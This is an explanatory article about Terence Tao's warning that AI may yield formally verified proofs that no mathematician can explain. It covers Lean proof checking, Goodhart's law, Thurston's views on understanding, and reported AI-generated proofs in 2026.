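# Terence Tao's warning that AI may produce proofs no one can explain

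## What Tao said, and what he meant by it

In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might soon produce a verified proof of some major result, but one that "no human understands well enough to explain". A verified proof is one in which a computer program has checked every step. Tao took the correctness of such a proof for granted. He worried that mathematicians could be certain an important statement is true without any of them being able to explain why.

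Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, one of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics. He also promotes the use of AI in research, and Quanta Magazine titled a 2026 article about him *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

He had raised the same worry at a Stanford symposium in May, and he repeated it in July in a public lecture, "Mathematics in the Age of AI", at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The Simons Foundation's *Free Public Events Will Bring the Wonder of Mathematics to Philadelphia* (2026) lists the lecture for the evening of 24 July. He spoke there of "100,000-line proofs" that "no one understands", sometimes not even the people who typed the prompts, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The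 more careful wording about a major result comes from *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the essay he adapted from the lecture. The essay appeared in mid-August, so reports that rely on it date the warning to that month.

### Checking without understanding

A proof is an argument that starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches a new one by steps that each follow logically from earlier ones. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Proofs in research journals work the same way, but they can run to hundreds of pages. Their authors also leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, so checking such a proof depends on the reader's judgement.

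The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales notes that a person could in theory do this by hand, but the number of steps makes it a job for software called a proof assistant. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant used for most of the AI proofs of 2026. Its users share a library called Mathlib, which holds definitions and theorems already written and checked in Lean. A new proof can cite a theorem from Mathlib much as a journal article cites an earlier article. In the example above, Mathlib would supply the definition of "even" and the rule for taking out the common factor 2, and the author would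 write only the few lines that connect them.

The program checks a proof one step at a time, accepting or rejecting each step according to the rules of logic. It needs no information about the argument's purpose, which step contains the new idea, or how anyone thought of it. Similarly, a clerk can check a column of sums without knowing what the money was for. The program can check a proof of a million lines in the same way, though it takes longer.

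McBurnett (2026) describes doing this in *After the heroes*. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical papers in the autumn of 2026, he downloaded all the accompanying Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, but he says he understood none of them.

A person still has to check one thing, because the program certifies the statement as the author wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the theorem the author claims to have proved. When Tao announced a public registry of Lean proofs in August, he wrote in *Palomar* (2026) that a careful reader has to confirm that Lean accepts the proof, that nobody has slipped in an extra axiom, and that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary words. These checks require someone to understand what the theorem says, but not why it holds.

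Tao sees this as largely good news. AI systems can write false proofs that look convincing, and he told Live Science, for *Proof by intimidation*, that forcing them to write in a formally verified language "solves most of the problem". In the same article, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out that incomplete understanding is nothing new. Some papers have twenty authors who each understand one part, and nobody understands the whole. That is a fair point, but Tao's case is different because every part of a twenty-author paper has at least one person who can answer questions about it, whereas a long AI proof may have no such person for any part.

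### An argument that begins with an assumption

Tao's central question in the essay is how the mathematical community should respond to AI. He describes the question as political, ethical and cultural as well as mathematical, and says that pure logic cannot settle it. He still uses the format of a mathematical paper, with numbered conjectures and hypotheses, to separate two matters that people tend to argue about at once.

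One of these is what AI can do. Tao's "AI Capability Conjecture" is that before long some AI tools will, at some cost and under some supervision, carry out some research-level tasks in some fields with some rate of success. This is a template in which each "some" is a blank, and people who disagree about AI are often filling in the blanks differently. In a weak version, an expert might get a minor result out of a model at great expense. If even that were false, mathematicians could carry on as before. In the strongest versions, AI does most of the work cheaply, and it is hard to see how the profession's present customs could survive, particularly if mathematicians keep valuing solved problems above everything else.

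Tao thought public debate had become stuck on this point and relied on poor evidence. Developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often do not disclose how many attempts a result took, how much humans helped or how much computing it used. People also confuse whether a version of the conjecture is true with whether they would like it to be. He briefly mentioned one controlled test, the First Proof project.

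Tao instead proposes what he calls the Working Hypothesis, which is that AI tools will reasonably soon be able to perform a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematical tasks, with reasonable success, quality, supervision and cost. He asks readers to assume this for the length of the essay, whether or not they believe or welcome it, so that they can consider what mathematicians are trying to achieve. He means both the aims mathematicians pursue in practice and those they state to students and funding agencies. His partial list includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training the next generation, adding to a shared body of knowledge and making things of lasting beauty.

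In the past these aims advanced together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique along the way. Others adopted it, students learned it, textbooks followed, and it was sometimes applied in another field. Solving problems could therefore serve as a measure of progress on the other aims, and nobody had to state them. Tao expects AI to break this link through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

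Tao asks readers only to suppose that more capable tools will arrive, so critics cannot refute his argument with the common reply that a current model fails to solve some problem. But his conclusions have force only if such tools do arrive. On 11 September 2026, less than four weeks after the date on the essay, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It treats the August hypothesis as fact, stating that large language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

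### Five versions of one goal

The warning comes in the middle of a case study of problem solving, in which Tao tries to write down what mathematicians want from it. He starts with the obvious answer and amends it four times, each time because he finds a way someone could satisfy it and still produce something of little use.

Solving as many unsolved problems as possible does not work as a goal, because anyone who aims only at the number of solutions will produce many wrong ones. This problem long predates AI, and Tao's example is that every mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

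So the solutions must also be verified. AI has sped up this stage too, through autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into the language of a proof assistant. Tao observes that the credibility of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. He then asks what happens if an AI tool produces a long, correct proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. His warning about a major result follows in the same paragraph.

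Tao says that this "is no longer hypothetical", citing a website that collects the problems of the twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The site already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to do so. These cases show that a proof can exist without anyone who understands it. They do not quite show what Tao warns of, partly because nobody had verified the proofs and partly because an Erdős problem is seldom a major result. As of August 2026, a proof of a major result that no one could explain was still a forecast.

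The next version of the goal adds that the community must be able to follow the result. This requires exposition, the writing and speaking by which mathematicians explain proofs to one another. Tao considers AI tools' record at exposition mixed, though they should improve if the Working Hypothesis holds. Even a correct and readable proof can be forgotten if no other mathematician cares about it or builds on it. Authors can help by describing the false starts and insights behind a result. According to the Simons Foundation, Tao admitted in the lecture that mathematicians had never put much emphasis on this and had relied on outcomes instead, which worked until someone found a way to automate the outcomes without the process.

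Tao therefore adds acceptance, which requires other mathematicians to "digest" the result, meaning that they come to understand it, value it and use it in their own work. Volunteer editors and referees do much of this, with little credit. AI filters could spare them some hopeless submissions, but Tao does not believe journals can do without human referees. Authors and their tools can encourage acceptance with good writing, but they cannot bring it about by themselves.

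The final version of the goal requires that, after publication, a result enter the definitive theory of its field, a stage that Tao calls canonicalization. Mathematicians restate the theorem at its natural level of generality, replace the "first proof" with the "right proof", connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students from textbooks. This is the slowest stage, and in his view the most valuable. He told the audience in Philadelphia that engineers and physicists want to look results up in a textbook rather than search recent journal articles. AI developers also depend on this stage, because their models are trained on theories that mathematicians have rebuilt and tidied over centuries.

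Tao's pipeline has five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community accept it, and working it into the canon. According to Tao, only the first was ever an explicit goal. The others mostly happened without deliberate effort as long as proofs were scarce and finding one required understanding it. If AI multiplies the output of the first stage, he expects a backlog at every later one. Proofs would pile up faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, well-written papers faster than volunteers can referee them, and published theorems faster than the community can put them in final form. He calls this "proof indigestion". Its most conspicuous form is the unexplained proof of a major result, which leads him to propose a rule about what journals should publish.

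### The comparison with the crisis in foundations

Tao opens the essay with some history that explains why he is less gloomy than the warning suggests. For centuries mathematicians reasoned about numbers, sets and infinities without saying exactly what these were, and left such questions to philosophers. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. By definition, this set is a member of itself if and only if it is not, so the informal rules everyone had used for forming sets led to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system can prove its own consistency.

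In Tao's account, the turbulence lasted roughly from 1900 to 1930 and left mathematicians with an explicit, standard framework of axioms and rules. They could inspect it, teach it and eventually hand it to machines, and proof assistants could not exist without it. Tao believes that mathematics is entering a comparable period, but that the strain now falls on its goals and values: what counts as a contribution, what deserves reward, when a result counts as understood, and who or what has done the work. These are unwritten, as the foundations were until a crisis forced mathematicians to write them down. He argues that examining them and setting them out will make the community stronger and more resilient than before. He thinks the exercise worthwhile even if the Working Hypothesis turns out to be false.

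The comparison has limits. Logicians could settle a good part of the earlier crisis by proving theorems, but Tao says that logic will not settle this one. The earlier crisis also arose within mathematics, while the present one involves companies with a financial interest in announcing solved problems. In Philadelphia, Tao urged his colleagues not to let "external actors" set the rules for them. The lesson that mainly carries over from 1900 is that a discipline can gain from being made to state its assumptions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that mathematicians will agree on their values as they did on their axioms.

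Others at the congress were less hopeful. Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, contrast Tao's lecture with one by Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal and was temporarily leaving mathematics to work for Google DeepMind. Tsimerman expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions, and said of the loss of mathematics in its present form that "it's ok to grieve that". If he is right, AI will not stay confined to the early stages of Tao's pipeline. Tao would presumably reply that canonicalization needs broad and deliberate agreement among mathematicians, which is why he thinks it is the stage least open to optimisation by AI tools. Better tools could supply candidates for the right proof of a theorem, but mathematicians would still have to choose among them.

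### Before and after Philadelphia

Tao had made much of this argument in the spring. The programme of Stanford's *Future of Mathematics Symposium* (2026) lists his keynote, "New mathematical workflows", for 2 May. His test of success there was whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026). An anonymous transcript of the keynote, Tao's *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, shows a simpler scheme than the one he used in July, with only three stages: generation, verification and digestion. He said that all three had been hard until about a year earlier, and that a person who had spent months finding a proof had usually done much of the checking and digesting too. AI had since made generation and verification much faster, but not digestion. He called a proof that had been generated and verified but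 not digested "two-thirds of a proof". By July he had divided digestion into exposition, acceptance and canonicalization, which let him say more exactly where a result might get stuck.

In the keynote, Tao also described an "incentive gap", which the essay touches on only lightly. He imagined an AI system turning the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, into a million lines of tangled Lean code. Mathematicians would learn only that the theorem is true. A well-organised version would be far more useful. But the profession rewards whoever comes first, and few people would volunteer to redo the machine's work properly, so an unexplained proof could make an explained one less likely.

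A questioner at Stanford objected that Szemerédi's theorem, on regular patterns in large sets of whole numbers, also began with a complicated and opaque proof, and that mathematicians later found more illuminating ones. Tao agreed that this often happens and that an incomprehensible AI proof might soon inspire better ones, which he thought was already beginning to happen. But he worried about the rate, because a field can absorb one such theorem at a time but would run out of people able to explain ten or a hundred. His warning is that AI may find proofs faster than people can come to understand them. He has not claimed that the proofs will remain beyond human understanding for good.

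Michael Freedman, another Fields medallist, did not find the prospect alarming. He told the Stanford symposium that machine-verified answers to questions mathematicians care about but do not understand would be among the "most fascinating and exciting events", comparable to the landing of space aliens.

By the autumn Tao no longer treated proof abundance as hypothetical. His lecture at Caltech on 9 October had been in preparation for over a year under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but recent events changed it significantly, as Tao (2026) explained in a blog post, *Math 2.0*. In his slides for *Math 2.0*, he describes proof abundance as something that mathematicians "are now entering", and the single-minded pursuit of solved problems as "actively harmful". He also cautions that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even with massive spending on computation, a point that press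 releases tend to omit.

A week later Numberphile, a video channel about mathematics, published an interview with him called "No More Heroes". In the passages that McBurnett quotes, Tao says that mathematics is moving into "an industrial era" of much larger projects. He contrasts it with a "heroic age", represented by Andrew Wiles working in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, a picture he calls romantic. "Exciting new things are possible", he says, "but some things are being lost". In the heroic picture, the person who found the proof could also explain it, but an industrial process doesn't necessarily include such a person.

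Tao was more optimistic at Harvard in November, where he called the future of mathematics "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026). He told the audience that AI was becoming very good at the parts of mathematics that a machine can verify, but that the way it did so "does not produce human understanding" and that it still could not write a good textbook.

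## Why proving and understanding can come apart

The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Two short proofs of this show how a person can be certain that a statement is true with or without seeing why.

One proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² uses induction, which means showing that a statement holds for 1 and that, whenever it holds for one whole number, it also holds for the next. For *n* = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, so the first *n* + 1 odd numbers add up to *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². The statement therefore holds for every *n*.

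A proof assistant would accept this argument in a few lines. A reader can check each step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. The argument also requires someone to have already guessed the answer *n*², and it doesn't explain where the guess came from.

The other proof builds a square out of tiles, starting with one. An L-shaped border of three more tiles turns it into a 2 × 2 square, and a border of five turns that into a 3 × 3 square. Enlarging an *n* × *n* square takes *n* tiles along one side, *n* along the adjacent side and one in the corner, which makes 2*n* + 1, the next odd number. So odd numbers add up to squares because they are the sizes of the borders between one square and the next. Someone who sees this could have discovered the formula, and can also extend the idea. A cube made of *n* × *n* × *n* blocks needs another 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 blocks to reach the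 next size, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must also be a cube, and it is 4³, or 64.

Both proofs give the same certainty. They would look almost alike in a formal language, because counting the border tiles uses the same identity, *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². The tiles also show why the pattern holds and provide an idea that works elsewhere, but a program can check the steps without either.

### Why solved problems were a good measure

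Solved problems could serve as a proxy for the other aims of mathematics because, as Tao puts it, all these aims were "positively correlated". Solved problems were a convenient proxy because people can count them and largely agree on which were hard.

The correlation between proving and understanding came from the way people work. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example from his childhood. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes. He looked at the differences between successive cubes (7, 19 and 37 in the block example) and tried to see why none of them is a cube. He failed, but he noticed that the differences between these differences rise in equal steps (12, 18, 24), and he found a similar rule for higher powers. When he was later taught about difference sequences,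 he understood them much better for having played with them. If an AI system had given him a proof, he would have had the theorem but missed these discoveries and the understanding they led to.

According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao has said that researchers who work out a proof slowly also gain expertise, explore the surrounding mathematics, find new directions and record instructive dead ends. Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that pure mathematicians pose problems mostly because earlier attempts to solve such problems helped the field develop, rather than because they desperately want the answers.

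The declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published in September compares famous problems to "landmarks and lighthouses" and says that solving one was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, writes that anyone who proved a difficult theorem mostly did not have to worry separately about its direction and significance. The profession based further proxies on this link between proof and insight. Baker notes that hiring and tenure committees have treated a journal's prestige as a sign of a paper's quality, and the papers as a sign of their author's ability.

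### How the link breaks

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. Tao uses the wording that Marilyn Strathern popularised in a 1997 article about audits of British universities. In universities, for example, the number of papers a mathematician publishes may be a fair guide to how much research they do. Once departments hire by that number, mathematicians have a reason to split one good paper into three.

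Mathematicians were pressing one another to publish more before AI arrived, as M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Departments count papers and citations, and committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it".

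Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law. The first is technical. He calls generative AI "ungrounded", meaning that it optimises for output that looks satisfactory, whether or not the output is what it appears to be. This makes it unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. The second reason is economic. The AI industry has a financial incentive to pursue results it can demonstrate, quote and turn into benchmarks, such as solved problems.

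The technical reason fits a language model that writes proofs in English, but it fits a system that writes in Lean much less well. In English, a correct proof and an incorrect one can look alike, so a system optimized for the look of a proof will produce some of each. Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, explains that many systems now alternate between informal reasoning and formal proof, partly because a formal checker gives a "strong signal for correctness". If the checker rejects a proof, the attempt has failed, however convincing it looks. The system is then optimized for correctness itself, provided that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

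Someone can satisfy a measure without cheating and still miss its purpose. A proof checker catches false proofs, but it accepts tangled arguments as well as illuminating ones. If a system searches for anything the checker will accept, nothing in particular steers it toward the illuminating ones. The gap Tao describes therefore remains, but it shifts from correctness to qualities the checker doesn't test, such as whether the proof contains a reusable idea and whether anyone can learn from it.

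Avigad describes a case of this from early 2026. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight-dimensional space. Eight years later a student, Sidharth Hariharan, began a project with her to write the proof in Lean. The project grew to include a team of volunteers, who worked from a detailed plan and accepted contributions from AI companies, revising the code to meet their own standards. One of those companies, Math Inc., then stopped communicating and some months later announced that its proving agent, Gauss, had completed the formal proof.

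The project formalized the proof of Viazovska's theorem, but Avigad calls the formalization "on its own, close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that later projects could use. They worried that AI-generated code, which tends to be verbose and narrowly focused, would remove any incentive to finish that work. Avigad directs an institute that promotes these tools, so he has no obvious motive to disparage them. He also reports that Math Inc. shared the credit and promised to help improve the code, and that it was too early to say how this would turn out.

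Someone also has to supply the statement to be checked, and finding the right statement can be most of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay Tao cites, David Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express, which a count of proofs doesn't measure.

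Tao's economic reason needs no such qualification, because companies can advertise a correct proof at least as easily as a doubtful one. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, Richard DeMillo and Lipton (2026) count 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's release of 6 October, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Such figures attract publicity, but no company has published a comparable count of the proofs a mathematician can now explain. That count would take months to establish and would probably be smaller.

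### Thurston's account of progress

The best-known defence of understanding as the aim of mathematics is the geometer William Thurston's 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston suggested that mathematicians ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics" instead of how they prove theorems. He rejected the picture of mathematics as a search for a deductive path from axioms and definitions to some statement. In his view, mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

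One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a massive computer calculation, and their proof caused a controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought people accepted the result and still wanted to understand why it was true. He compared this to printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realising that a list of answers was not what one wanted.

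Thurston also described how formal writing can lose understanding. He lists many ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, as the speed at one instant, and as what a curve looks like under ever higher magnification. He says the differences "start to evaporate" when someone translates these ideas into precise definitions. The same happens to the two proofs about odd numbers when both become a line of algebra.

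Another of Thurston's examples is directly relevant to Tao's warning, although it involves no computer. As a young man, Thurston worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers somewhat like the pages of a book. He proved major theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they said he was "cleaning it out". Thurston didn't believe he had exhausted it, and interesting questions remained for decades. He blamed his papers, which assumed background few readers had, and a system of credit that left little for anyone else. He had supposed people wanted answers, but concluded that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding".

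This is one man's recollection, and he acknowledges that a few people stayed and made progress. But it suggests that a rapid supply of correct theorems can harm a field even when their author is a human who can explain them. It also shows that the correlation in Tao's argument was looser than the medallists' phrase "a certain sign" implies, and AI may widen the existing gap between proving and understanding.

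Thurston had a personal stake in the question. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote him often forget he was answering a 1993 paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, which criticised speculative mathematics and used his work on the shapes of three-dimensional spaces as an example. He had never fully published the proof. By his own account, he had proved an important part of his conjecture, sent notes to about 1,200 people and lectured widely, but "the infrastructure was in my head". At a workshop in 1980, topologists could follow in two minutes parts of the argument that took an hour to explain to analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts.

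Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, praised Thurston's essay but complained that he had steered the discussion away from "the ultimate goal of proof in the written record". Thurston understood his theorem and could explain it in person, but other mathematicians had no adequate written proof. Tao warns of almost the reverse, where mathematicians have a complete written proof from an AI but nobody who can explain it.

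### What a theorem is worth without its explanation

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that "understanding and utility are inseparable". For this reason, he thinks it doesn't work for people who only want to apply mathematics to take verified answers from an AI system and leave the reasons to anyone who is curious, even though they might not mind doing so.

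Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding are unlikely to ask the question whose answer would help them most, and that mathematicians who answer questions in isolation are unlikely to supply what the rest of the world needs. For instance, an engineer might ask for a proof that an equation always has an exact solution, when a method for finding good approximate solutions would be more useful. Cohn says this is why applied mathematics so often depends on close collaboration between people with different expertise.

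Cohn offers two examples from pure mathematics. He had tried for years to solve the sphere-packing problem that Viazovska solved, and he says he gained from her success because her ideas opened up work he could contribute to. His other example is Shinichi Mochizuki's proposed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but the community has not been able to fully understand the papers, and they have had little impact. This example is weaker than it looks, because other mathematicians have disputed whether the proof is correct and may have declined to build on it for that reason. A verified proof would remove that doubt.

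Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues the opposite in the Proofs and Prompts responses. He says mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, treating them as black boxes by relying on the statement without looking at the proof. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, yet people use it. Nguyen concludes that verified machine proofs expand the mathematical toolkit, and he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury".

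As a graduate student, Thurston learned that people may cite a theorem without reading its full proof. This made him suspicious at first, but he was reassured that he could ask about a proof and someone would explain it or refer him to a person who could. An unexplained AI proof lacks that reassurance. A proof assistant partly makes up for the loss, and it makes black boxes safer in one respect, because when someone applies a theorem in Lean, the program checks that all its conditions hold, whereas a human author may overlook one.

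András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, defends AI results for their public benefit in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). If AI could find a cure for cancer in weeks, he argues, nobody would accept giving it up so that researchers could learn from running the experiments themselves. He sees no reason to treat important mathematical problems differently. But he has in mind a "checkable, human-readable proof", whose techniques others can study and generalise, rather than a bare yes-or-no answer. His argument about techniques therefore doesn't apply to a proof that nobody can read.

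Cohn's claim is persuasive for mathematics as a whole, but too strong if applied to every use of a theorem. Suppose someone knows only that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², and wants the sum of the first *n* even numbers. Each even number is one more than the odd number before it, so the answer is *n*² + *n*. They can work this out without the tiles. In research, too, it is enough to know that a theorem is true when it supplies a missing step in another argument, or shows that there is no point in looking for a counterexample. Similarly, a programmer can rely on a theorem that an algorithm always gives the right answer without knowing why the theorem is true.

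The formula for odd numbers doesn't show that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 is a cube, but anyone who remembers how the square grew can work it out. Mathematicians need the method of a proof when they want to extend a result to a new setting, or to see where the proof used the one condition their own case doesn't meet. They may also need it when a theorem states only that a solution exists, but its proof shows how to find one or how large it can be.

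How much this matters depends partly on what a mathematician wants. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Benjamin Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs "the residue of the work, not its product". For him, the product is human understanding. Gowers declined to sign the medallists' declaration mainly because it treats problem solving as only a tool for reaching understanding. He sees mathematicians as lying on a spectrum, and those at one end want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so. He thinks having people all along the spectrum has been good for the subject. Even mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems have a reason to understand a proof's method, since they may need it for the next problem.

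## How a computer certifies a proof that no one has read

A mathematician who cites a theorem without reading its proof depends on whoever checked the proof. When the checker is Lean, it matters exactly what Lean checks and what it assumes.

### What Lean does with a theorem

Here are a definition and a theorem in Lean, with a complete proof:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem double_isEven (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
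  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line defines a number *n* as even if *n* = 2*k* for some number *k*. (`Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` marks the definition as a statement that may be true or false.) The next line names the theorem and, after the second colon, states that *n* + *n* is even. The last line is the proof. Proving that *n* + *n* is even requires a number *k* and a proof that *n* + *n* = 2*k*, and the angle brackets hold those two items. Here *k* is *n* itself. The proof uses `Nat.two_mul`, a theorem from Lean's library which states that 2*n* = *n* + *n*, and `.symm` swaps the two sides.

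The formula in the last line is a proof term, which records the earlier theorems a proof uses and how they fit together. The kernel, the small program inside Lean that checks whether each step is valid, works out what the term proves and compares the result with the theorem's statement. Here it looks up `Nat.two_mul`, inserts *n*, swaps the sides and obtains *n* + *n* = 2*n*. It then replaces `IsEven (n + n)` with its definition, finds that the two agree and accepts the theorem. If the author had offered *n* + 1 as the number *k*, the term would have had to prove that *n* + *n* = 2(*n* + 1). It does not, so the kernel would have rejected it.

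People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They write commands called tactics, which Lean turns into a term. For example, `theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide` uses the tactic `decide`, which settles a statement by calculation. The university course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explain that the resulting term is tiny because the kernel does the sum while checking the term. A short term can therefore take a long time to check.

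Tactics can contain mistakes, and an AI system can arrive at a proof in any way, but neither matters as long as the kernel checks the resulting term. The kernel cannot check whether a definition is sensible, however. If the author had left out the 2 and defined *n* as even when *n* = *k* for some *k*, every number would count as even, and the kernel would accept a proof that 3 is even.

### How much longer a formal proof is

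The example is about as long in Lean as in English, but research proofs usually get longer when they are formalized. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), describes a measure of this growth called the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. He suspects it is very large in theoretical computer science. A reader replied that three formalizations of results about Turing machines, the field's idealised computers, had factors of around 1,000, and complained about the bookkeeping for the machines' tapes. A human author would cover most of that bookkeeping in a sentence.

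A formal proof is long partly because it has to include the steps that a human author skips, along with any definitions and background theorems that the library lacks. Another of Fortnow's readers, who maintains a largely AI-written library, finds that the size of the code depends much more on whether an AI wrote it than on the subject. Hales reports that Math Inc.'s formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions came to about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. His own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres in three dimensions, took people about 20 work-years to formalize, also in about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had generated in 11 days.

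The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 is longer still, at about 17 million lines. Writing it in Lean accounts for only part of that length, because the argument itself was enormous in the form that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had given it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude came to more than 250,000 pages. If those pages were a single text, there would be about 70 lines of Lean for each page, a modest de Bruijn factor. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. So the length of an AI's first formal proof is a poor guide to how long the proof needs to be.

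### Four questions about a Lean proof

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to claims that Lean has checked a theorem, on his Xena blog. He recommends asking four questions, particularly about AI-generated code: does the formal statement match the intended theorem, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean? Buzzard had in mind OpenAI's October release. Nobody had yet checked many of its proofs against all four questions, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

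The Riemann hypothesis was a much more public test of the guide. By 21 November the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), in which they answer the four questions in turn and certify the proof as correct.

#### The statement

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement, but no valid proof of it can exist. People would soon notice that mistake. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

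An expert can easily spot the error in those two lines, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library define the terms in its statement, including the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to none of the theorem's infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the system's success in proving the statement by far the best evidence that it is the right one, presumably because a wrongly defined group would have made the classification false.

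Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI's October release had Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published the code to accompany the papers and did not claim that it covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

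The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because Mathlib already contained the statement as a two-line definition. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The zeros of the function are the values of *s* at which it returns 0. Under Mathlib's definition, the hypothesis is that every zero has real part ½, unless it is a negative even number or equals 1. Mathematicians have long known that the negative even numbers are zeros, and regard them as trivial.

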